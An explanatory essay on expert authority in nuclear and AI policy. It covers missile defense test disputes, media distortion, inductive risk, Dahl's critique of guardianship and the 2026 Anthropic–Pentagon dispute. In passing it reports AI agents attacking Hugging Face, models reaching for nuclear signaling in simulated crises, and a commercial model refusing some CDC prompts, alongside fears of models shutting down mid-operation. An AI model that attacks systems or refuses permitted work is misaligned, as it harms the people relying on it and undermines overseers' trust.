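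People also disagree about what counts as a hit, as *Pentagon Disputes Netflix Series Over Claims on Missile Defense Reliability* (2025) points out. In a 2006 test, the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow without destroying it. The Missile Defense Agency recorded a hit, but the Pentagon's independent testing office recorded "no kill".

Grego's most important objection applies to both numbers. No test has included the decoys, jammers or multiple warheads that a serious enemy would use, so nobody knows how the system would do against them. David Parnas said much the same about missile defense software in 1985. Grego also faults the film, because its lone missile without decoys is about the easiest target the system could face. She writes that whether the defense works in the film "isn't really the right question".

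The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *What 'A House of Dynamite' Gets Right and Wrong About Missile Defense* (2025) adds that the military would fire more than two interceptors at a single missile. If each interceptor misses 45 percent of the time and the misses are unrelated, two will both miss about 20 percent of the time (0.45²) and four will all miss about 4 percent of the time. Chicago's odds would then be much better than the coin toss for each interceptor. But the misses may well be related. Grego says the malfunction in the film had occurred in three of the real failures, and a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next.

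Noah Oppenheim, who wrote the film, told PBS that the debate was between the Pentagon and "the wider community of experts". Elsewhere he listed some of them: Markey, a retired general, two journalists and the American Physical Society. These sources are not independent of each other, since Markey's figure comes from a newspaper that took it from the Society. That hardly matters here, because the test results are public and one person can establish the figure by counting them correctly.

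Markey also accused the Pentagon of dishonesty and of misleading the public for political gain. The Pentagon has a possible motive, since Congress has put $25 billion into President Trump's Golden Dome missile shield and the administration wants another $150 billion. It also has a history of optimism. According to Grego, an official predicted in 2003, before any interceptors were in the ground, that the system would be about 90 percent effective. When someone asked the head of the agency about this, he answered that "everybody can be right". But Markey didn't need the accusation, because the number of tests is enough to show that the 100 percent figure is weak.

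The Washington Times (2025) reports that an unnamed official continued to call the results "very, very good". The film did not settle the policy question either. The RAND commentary *'House of Dynamite' and Where U.S. Missile Defense Goes from Here* (2025) suggested that the film could increase interest in better protection, while Grego hoped viewers would not conclude that a little more spending would make them safe.

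### Tom Nichols and the defense of expertise

Tom Nichols, one of the journalists on Oppenheim's list, wrote the best-known recent defense of experts. He taught at the U.S. Naval War College for 25 years, according to Newmag's *Tom Nichols*, and his books include *No Use*, about the role of nuclear weapons in American security.

In *The Death of Expertise* (2017), Nichols argues that many Americans have gone beyond doubting particular experts and now think their own opinion on any subject is as good as a specialist's. He cites a 2014 survey about Russia's intervention in Ukraine. The further people placed Ukraine from its true position on a map, the more they wanted the United States to intervene with force. Someone who can't find a country may still be right about what to do there, but not knowing where it is probably doesn't make them a better judge.

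Nichols acknowledges that experts can fail by stretching their authority into another field, by predicting instead of explaining, and occasionally by lying. His example of stretching is Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician and campaigner against nuclear weapons who often spoke in public in the 1980s about technical matters such as how well missile silos could withstand an attack. Ball similarly complains that Hinton stretches his authority when he talks about consciousness.

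The main reply to Nichols is that distrust can be a reasonable response to failure. Murray, who took Nichols's side in the argument with Rogan, conceded that experts' serious mistakes had made public distrust "inevitable". On nuclear weapons, the American government went to war in 2003 over Iraqi weapons that did not exist, and Richard Lugar's experts expected several more nuclear states than emerged. Someone who trusts official warnings about secret weapons programs less because of these cases is responding to evidence.

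This reply is correct, but it supports less than people like Smith want. When experts fail, we have reason to trust the people who failed less on that kind of question. A comedian deserves more trust only if they have a record of being right. One or two correct calls aren't enough, because so many outsiders comment on everything that some will be right about school closures by luck.

Defenders of experts can overreach too. Ball reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said a person would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves warn of extinction. Sanders is right that people should listen, which is a modest demand. But he supported it by mentioning Hinton's Nobel Prize, which doesn't answer Ball's objection that knowing how AI works is different from knowing how humanity could end.

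Nichols sided with the film in 2025. *The Atlantic* ran his article under the headline "The Military's Missile Defense System Cannot Be as Good as It Says", which *Will Kathryn Bigelow Movie Influence Our Nuclear Future?* reproduces. So the most prominent defender of expertise told the public not to believe the government agency that runs the system. This is consistent with his defense of expertise, because he defends knowledge, and an agency with access to all the test data can still describe it badly.

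### How the press makes experts

Most people meet experts through journalists, who choose whom to call. Time cites a 2013 study of news in nine countries that found experts made up 26 percent of the sources in online news, 19 percent in print and 10 percent on television. A reporter working alone on a Sunday will usually call a familiar name. Being quoted makes that expert more familiar, so the next reporter calls the same person. Both the expert and the news outlet gain authority from the quotation. In Goldman's terms, this efficiently produces reputational experts, whether or not they are objective experts.

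Reporters also use quotations in place of evidence. Time cites the media scholar Matt Carlson, who argues that attributing a claim lets a journalist print it without checking it, because the burden of proof passes to the source. A reporter who wrote "AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone" would have to defend the number, but one who writes that Hubinger thinks so only has to quote him correctly. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all the evidence he had. A gentler question would also have worked, such as which part of his answer Coxon knew from his job.

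Headlines often leave out the qualifications in experts' claims. The specialists in Al-Sibai's article described a "slippery slope" toward relying on AI too much, but the headline was "Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War". PC Gamer's headline referred to AI "controlling our nukes", though the retired general quoted in the article had said only that AI would find its way into everything. Readers who see only the headlines may think the experts are hysterical and blame them for wording that an editor chose.

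The 95 percent figure changed in a similar way. In Kenneth Payne's study, it was the share of simulated crises in which both sides used nuclear signaling, which does not require using a weapon. In February 2026, the New York Post ran the headline "Bloodthirsty AI models more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts". No humans played Payne's games, so his study can't support that comparison.

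In June Singer called the headline accurate and wrote that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". Each game had many turns, so "95% of the time" makes it sound as if the models chose nuclear weapons at nearly every opportunity. Singer then used the study as an example of researchers fixating on the wrong danger. Each person shortened what the last one had written, and the claim became a little more dramatic each time without anyone needing to lie.

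False balance is a different fault. Reporters give two sides equal space when the evidence strongly favors one. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied how leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it, long after most scientists had accepted the first.

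Whether equal coverage creates false balance depends on the question. Giving equal space to supporters and opponents of letting AI launch nuclear weapons would mislead readers, because almost no specialist supports it. But experts in the 2024 survey disagreed widely about the risk of nuclear war, so a story could accurately give high and low estimates equal space. In the dispute over the film, reporters could have printed the date and result of each of the 20 tests instead of balancing "100 percent" against "coin toss."

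### What the public believes

Trust in scientists has survived the attacks. In October 2024, 76 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. That was down from 87 percent in April 2020, early in the pandemic, but slightly up from 73 percent in 2023. The 2024 figure was 88 percent among Democrats and 66 percent among Republicans. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed almost 72,000 people and found average trust of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. All these figures predate the alarm of September 2026.

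Trust in people who work on AI seems to depend on who employs them. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues asked more than 17,000 people in 17 countries whom they trusted to develop and govern AI in the public interest. Between 76 and 82 percent had confidence in universities, research organizations and the armed forces, while about a third had little or no confidence in governments and technology companies. People trust the armed forces more than technology companies, yet a military that used AI in a nuclear command center would mostly buy it from those companies.

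Americans don't simply adopt the opinions of AI experts either. In surveys that Pew published in April 2025, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. This gap doesn't prove distrust, since people may have listened to worried experts instead of typical ones. No large survey seems to have measured how much people trust nuclear weapons specialists.

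In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), Ralph Barnes and colleagues tested which attacks make people doubt a scientific claim. They gave 439 students and then 199 other adults a series of claims, most of them followed by an attack on the evidence, the scientist, or both. Saying that the scientist had a conflict of interest lowered belief in the claim about as much as saying that the evidence was flawed or that the scientist had committed fraud. Saying that the scientist had a poor education or a reputation for sloppy work had little effect.

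If this holds outside the laboratory, people who want to discredit an expert have good reason to mention money and little reason to look at the evidence. A listener should look mainly at the evidence and give little weight to the money. The participants read short claims about unfamiliar subjects and never saw the scientist reply, so the experiment can't show whether a good reply would have undone the effect.

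## Which parts of the question should experts settle?

Two people can accept everything experts tell them about an AI early warning tool and still disagree about whether the United States should install it, because the decision depends on both facts about how the tool behaves and a judgment about which mistakes are worse.

### A tool that makes different mistakes

Suppose the present warning system would miss 10 of every 100 real attacks and raises one serious false alarm every ten years. A new AI tool would miss 2 of every 100 but would raise four serious false alarms every ten years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in the next ten years is 1 percent, and that each serious false alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a mistaken launch. All these numbers are hypothetical.

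| Outcome within ten years | Present system | AI tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack comes and the system misses it | 10 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 8 fewer |
| A false alarm causes a mistaken launch | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 3 more |

Anna and Ben both accept these figures. Anna thinks the two disasters are equally bad, so she wants the tool, which prevents eight missed attacks for every three mistaken launches it causes. Ben thinks a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as a missed attack. He counts the three extra launches as equal to 30 missed attacks, so he wants to keep the present system. Anyone who thinks a mistaken launch is more than 8/3 (about 2.7) times as bad as a missed attack should side with Ben.

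Both have sensible reasons. Ben points out that a mistaken launch starts a war, while a missed warning doesn't cause the attack, and enough American weapons would survive it to retaliate later. Anna replies that a surprise attack could kill the president and much of the government before anyone had moved to safety, and that a government's first duty is to protect its own citizens.

Experts could narrow this disagreement. They might be able to estimate how many people each disaster would kill, or judge whether unreliable warning systems would tempt an enemy to attack. But they have no special knowledge of whether Russian deaths matter as much as American ones, or whether it is worse to kill people by mistake than to fail to protect them.

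Someone may also choose between Anna and Ben without noticing. Detection software usually has a threshold for raising an alarm, and lowering it means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. A programmer who leaves the threshold at its default has in effect made that choice.

### How much evidence is enough?

Values also affect how much evidence people should want before they believe something. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid this, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and they have to decide how much is enough to accept it. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call the danger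 of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Suppose that, after long trials, engineers are 95 percent sure that the warning tool raises no more than four serious false alarms in ten years. That much certainty would be enough for a spam filter but may not be for a nuclear warning system, so an engineer who tells the Pentagon that the tool "meets the standard" has already judged how bad a mistake would be.

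Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report the 95 percent and let others decide what to do with it. This also suits how people use science, since the same finding can inform many decisions with different stakes.

Rudner answered that a report of 95 percent is itself a claim, and the engineers have to decide when they have enough evidence to make it instead of reporting 90 percent. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that scientists make many smaller choices before they have any probability to report. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about how many showed tumors. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous.

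The engineers would face the same problem. Suppose the tool raised 12 false alarms in its trials but withdrew 4 within seconds. The engineers could report 12 or 8. They would also have to invent the attacks for the trials, and a tool that catches every simple attack may miss one that uses decoys.

Jeffrey's advice still seems mostly right. The engineers can report both 8 and 12, and say which of their choices changed the results most. They can't do this for the hundreds of minor choices in a large project, so their values will still have some influence on the numbers. Officials therefore have a reason to tell the engineers before the trials which kind of mistake worries the government more. But this influence doesn't justify letting the engineers make the final decision, since nothing in the argument suggests that they have better values than other people.

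### Dahl's case against guardians

Plato thought that an elite with superior knowledge and character should govern. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this guardianship and thought that nuclear weapons were probably the best argument for it, because few subjects are as complex and none has such large consequences. But Dahl (1985) argued against guardianship in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture based on his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*.

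True guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge, and the will to pursue the public good instead of their own. Dahl listed moral questions that nuclear policymakers can't avoid, such as whether a country may risk nuclear war to deter an enemy, which targets it may attack, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Weapons specialists have no training in these questions, and Dahl suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense. Carol Cohn's experience gives this suspicion some support, because learning the strategists' language made nuclear war less frightening to her.

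One of Dahl's examples has the same structure as the warning tool case. The United States can choose a strategy that has a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely but would leave nearly every American dead if war came. Or it can choose one that makes war more likely but would limit the deaths to perhaps a quarter of the population. Dahl said that there is no expert answer to such a choice.

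Even with numbers, the choice between the two strategies depends on what someone values. If the risk of war is 2 percent under the first strategy and 10 percent under the second, and a war would kill everyone under the first but a quarter of the population under the second, the expected deaths are 2 percent and 2.5 percent of the population, respectively. Someone who wants the fewest expected deaths should choose the first strategy, but someone who cares most that the country survives could reasonably choose the second.

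Dahl also thought specialists were less competent than they seemed, even on technical matters. The United States put several warheads on each missile although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same, and the Pentagon later wanted both sides to go back to single warheads. In 1982 the main American warning center still had no reliable backup power. But these examples don't show that anyone else would do better. Dahl relied on a review that found that experts had almost no advantage in forecasting, but Tetlock's proliferation specialists later showed a clear advantage. The moral argument is much stronger, because it would hold even if the experts never made a technical mistake.

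Dahl objected to handing power permanently to guardians, which leaves people able to regain it only by revolution. His objection does not cover officers who run a warning center for an elected government, because a democracy can take back the authority it delegates to specialists.

### Secrecy, speed and complexity

Few people today propose rule by Plato's guardians, but leaving nuclear decisions to specialists has more practical arguments behind it. If the government published how often the warning tool misses attacks and why, an enemy could learn how to get past it. A missile attack leaves no time for a debate. And voters who don't understand the tool might choose badly even by their own standards. Anna, for example, could vote against it because of a film about killer robots, when accurate figures would have shown her that it prevents more disasters than it causes.

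According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), Dahl wrote in 1953 that "the political processes of democracy do not operate effectively" in atomic energy policy, and he considered this hardly debatable.

The argument from speed applies to fewer decisions than it seems to. Van Buuren notes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that in every nuclear state with accessible information, the executive, usually a president or prime minister, decides on nuclear use. But only a decision to retaliate before the enemy's missiles land has to be made within minutes. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. The decision to install a warning tool takes years, which leaves time for hearings and one or two elections.

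The need for speed puts the decision in the hands of one politician, who may know less about nuclear weapons than anybody else on the emergency call, so it isn't an argument for rule by experts. Dahl quotes a former official who was in charge of the briefcase with the president's launch codes. As far as that official knew, no president from Johnson to Carter received an update on the briefcase's contents after taking office, although the contents changed constantly.

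Secrecy is a better reason to keep the error rates from the public than to exclude the public from the whole decision. Members of Congress with access to secret information could examine the rates in private, while everyone else argued openly about how much worse a mistaken launch is than a missed attack. Voters would still have to trust those members about the figures. Complexity is likewise a reason to leave only the technical questions to experts, because a voter can understand the disagreement between Anna and Ben without knowing how an infrared sensor works.

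Even so, voters don't fully control nuclear weapons. Van Buuren points out that they can punish a president for a bad decision but can't reverse a launch. Also, most of the people a nuclear war would harm live in other countries and have no vote.

### Would the public be more cautious?

Some supporters of public control hope that ordinary people would be more reluctant than officials to use nuclear weapons. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60 percent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike in a hypothetical war that would kill two million Iranians but save 20,000 American soldiers. Yet in a survey that Stephen Herzog and colleagues published in 2022, 65 percent of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons by treaty.

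These results aren't strictly contradictory, since someone can want to abolish a weapon and be willing to use it in the meantime. But public support varies a lot with the scenario. In the experiment that Slovic and Lin describe, only 27.6 percent supported a nuclear strike that would kill two million people when avoiding the strike would cause no additional American deaths.

Elites may be more restrained than the public, at least in exercises. In 2018 Reid Pauly examined records of 26 American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and experts who played them were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But the players had colleagues who could object and much more time than people answering a survey, so the public might have been just as careful under the same conditions.

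Politicians and the public may also disagree about automation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) further describes their experiments on an automated Russian nuclear threat against NATO. Members of the British public thought automation made accidental nuclear use significantly more likely, but members of Parliament (MPs) did not. The House of Commons has only 650 members, so any survey of MPs is small and could easily miss a real difference.

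If the public really does worry more than politicians about accidents caused by automation, which group is right is a factual question that experts should try to answer. How dangerous automation is doesn't depend on how worried either group is.

The better argument for public control is therefore that the public bears the risk, and that nobody has shown that specialists are better at weighing one kind of disaster against another. The argument shouldn't depend on the public being gentler or wiser. Citizens are better placed to influence policy in advance, through elections and legislatures, after hearing the arguments on both sides. The surveys suggest that a poll during a crisis would be a poor form of public control, because the wording of the question could change the answer.

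### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went to court over who decides how the American military may use AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

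Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic wanted AI to launch nuclear weapons, but a disagreement over a hypothetical nuclear attack made their dispute worse. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a defense official said the Pentagon had asked whether it could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile. The official said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

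The reports differ even on when this happened. The Inquirer puts it in January, while Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* puts it in early December. Without a record of the conversation, outsiders can't tell which date is right.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Three days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers who might, for example, spy on it or sabotage its systems.

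The Pentagon mainly argues that the government, not a company, should have the final say over lawful military operations. It also says it can't rely on a supplier that might "pull the plug" because of "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that military planners face real uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system.

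Anthropic argues that Claude isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law doesn't address the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models fail, not from second-guessing the military's expertise. He also said publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

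The courts have disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the company had no secret access to the models it had supplied, and noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic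 as supply chain risk* (2026)). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic probably knows more about that than the Pentagon, but it has a reputation for safety to protect. Whether a model might shut down is partly a technical question too. Anthropic can't switch off the government's version of Claude or see how the Pentagon uses it, but training can make a model refuse requests. In 2025 a commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Tests on the military version could show how often it would refuse.

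Anthropic's knowledge of its models is less relevant to surveillance. The company can warn that Claude may collect more information than a user intended, but whether the government should watch its citizens on a large scale is a question about rights, on which Anthropic has no more authority than anyone else.

Refusing to sell a product for some uses doesn't make a company a guardian in Dahl's sense. The Pentagon could buy from competitors, and officials said the other leading firms had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work. Anthropic's limits would be closer to a veto if every capable developer imposed them. The Pentagon has a fair point that commanders can't plan around a tool if its maker may object halfway through an operation, but it could solve this by changing suppliers. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, recommended canceling the contract instead of punishing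 the company.

"All lawful uses" also leaves a lot undecided when the law is older than the technology. Congress could set rules for what the military may do with AI, which would give voters more influence than a company's contract or a defense secretary's memo does.

### Should AI researchers lead arms control?

Others want AI researchers to have a larger role in international agreements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has made the world safer but isn't ready for military AI. Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory.

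Their best argument is that compliance with an agreement is harder to verify for AI than for nuclear weapons. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors have nothing similar for AI. Two copies of a model can run on identical computers and behave differently, and researchers who study how models work internally can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

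Another difficulty is that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI also changes so fast that a treaty could be out of date before negotiators finish it. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for binding limits, and discuss measures to build confidence, such as governments sharing information about their military AI.

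All this is a good reason for AI researchers to lead the search for ways to verify an agreement, since hardly anyone else could. But it doesn't mean they should decide what the agreement limits. Governments, not the physicists who built the neutron detector, negotiated which missiles to ban, and the Senate had to approve the treaty. Fujimoto and Benz's proposal is more modest than its title suggests, because they mostly ask for leadership in research.

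An agreement on AI in early warning would also involve the choice between Anna and Ben. One country might want to ban any tool that adds false alarms, while another, with fewer weapons that could survive a surprise attack, might worry more about failing to detect one. AI researchers could tell both governments what a tool does, but their expertise wouldn't settle which government is asking for too much.

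### Accepting the facts without handing over the decision

A president who accepts the engineers' error rates is deferring to them on the facts, but one who asks them whether to install the tool and signs whatever they recommend has handed over the decision. The difference can be hard to see because the president signs the order in both cases. One way to tell is to ask whether the outcome would have changed if the president had cared more about false alarms. If the engineers gave only a recommendation, it probably wouldn't have, because the recommendation already reflects their own view of how much each kind of error matters.

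Decision support software raises the same problem in a crisis. A system that recommends a single option has already weighed the possible disasters against each other, and a leader with six minutes left may not ask how. The leader formally decides, but whoever built or trained the system determined how much each disaster counts.

Experts can avoid this by making their advice conditional. The engineers could tell the president that the tool is worth installing if, and only if, a mistaken launch is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a missed attack. The president could then accept all their figures and still side with Ben.
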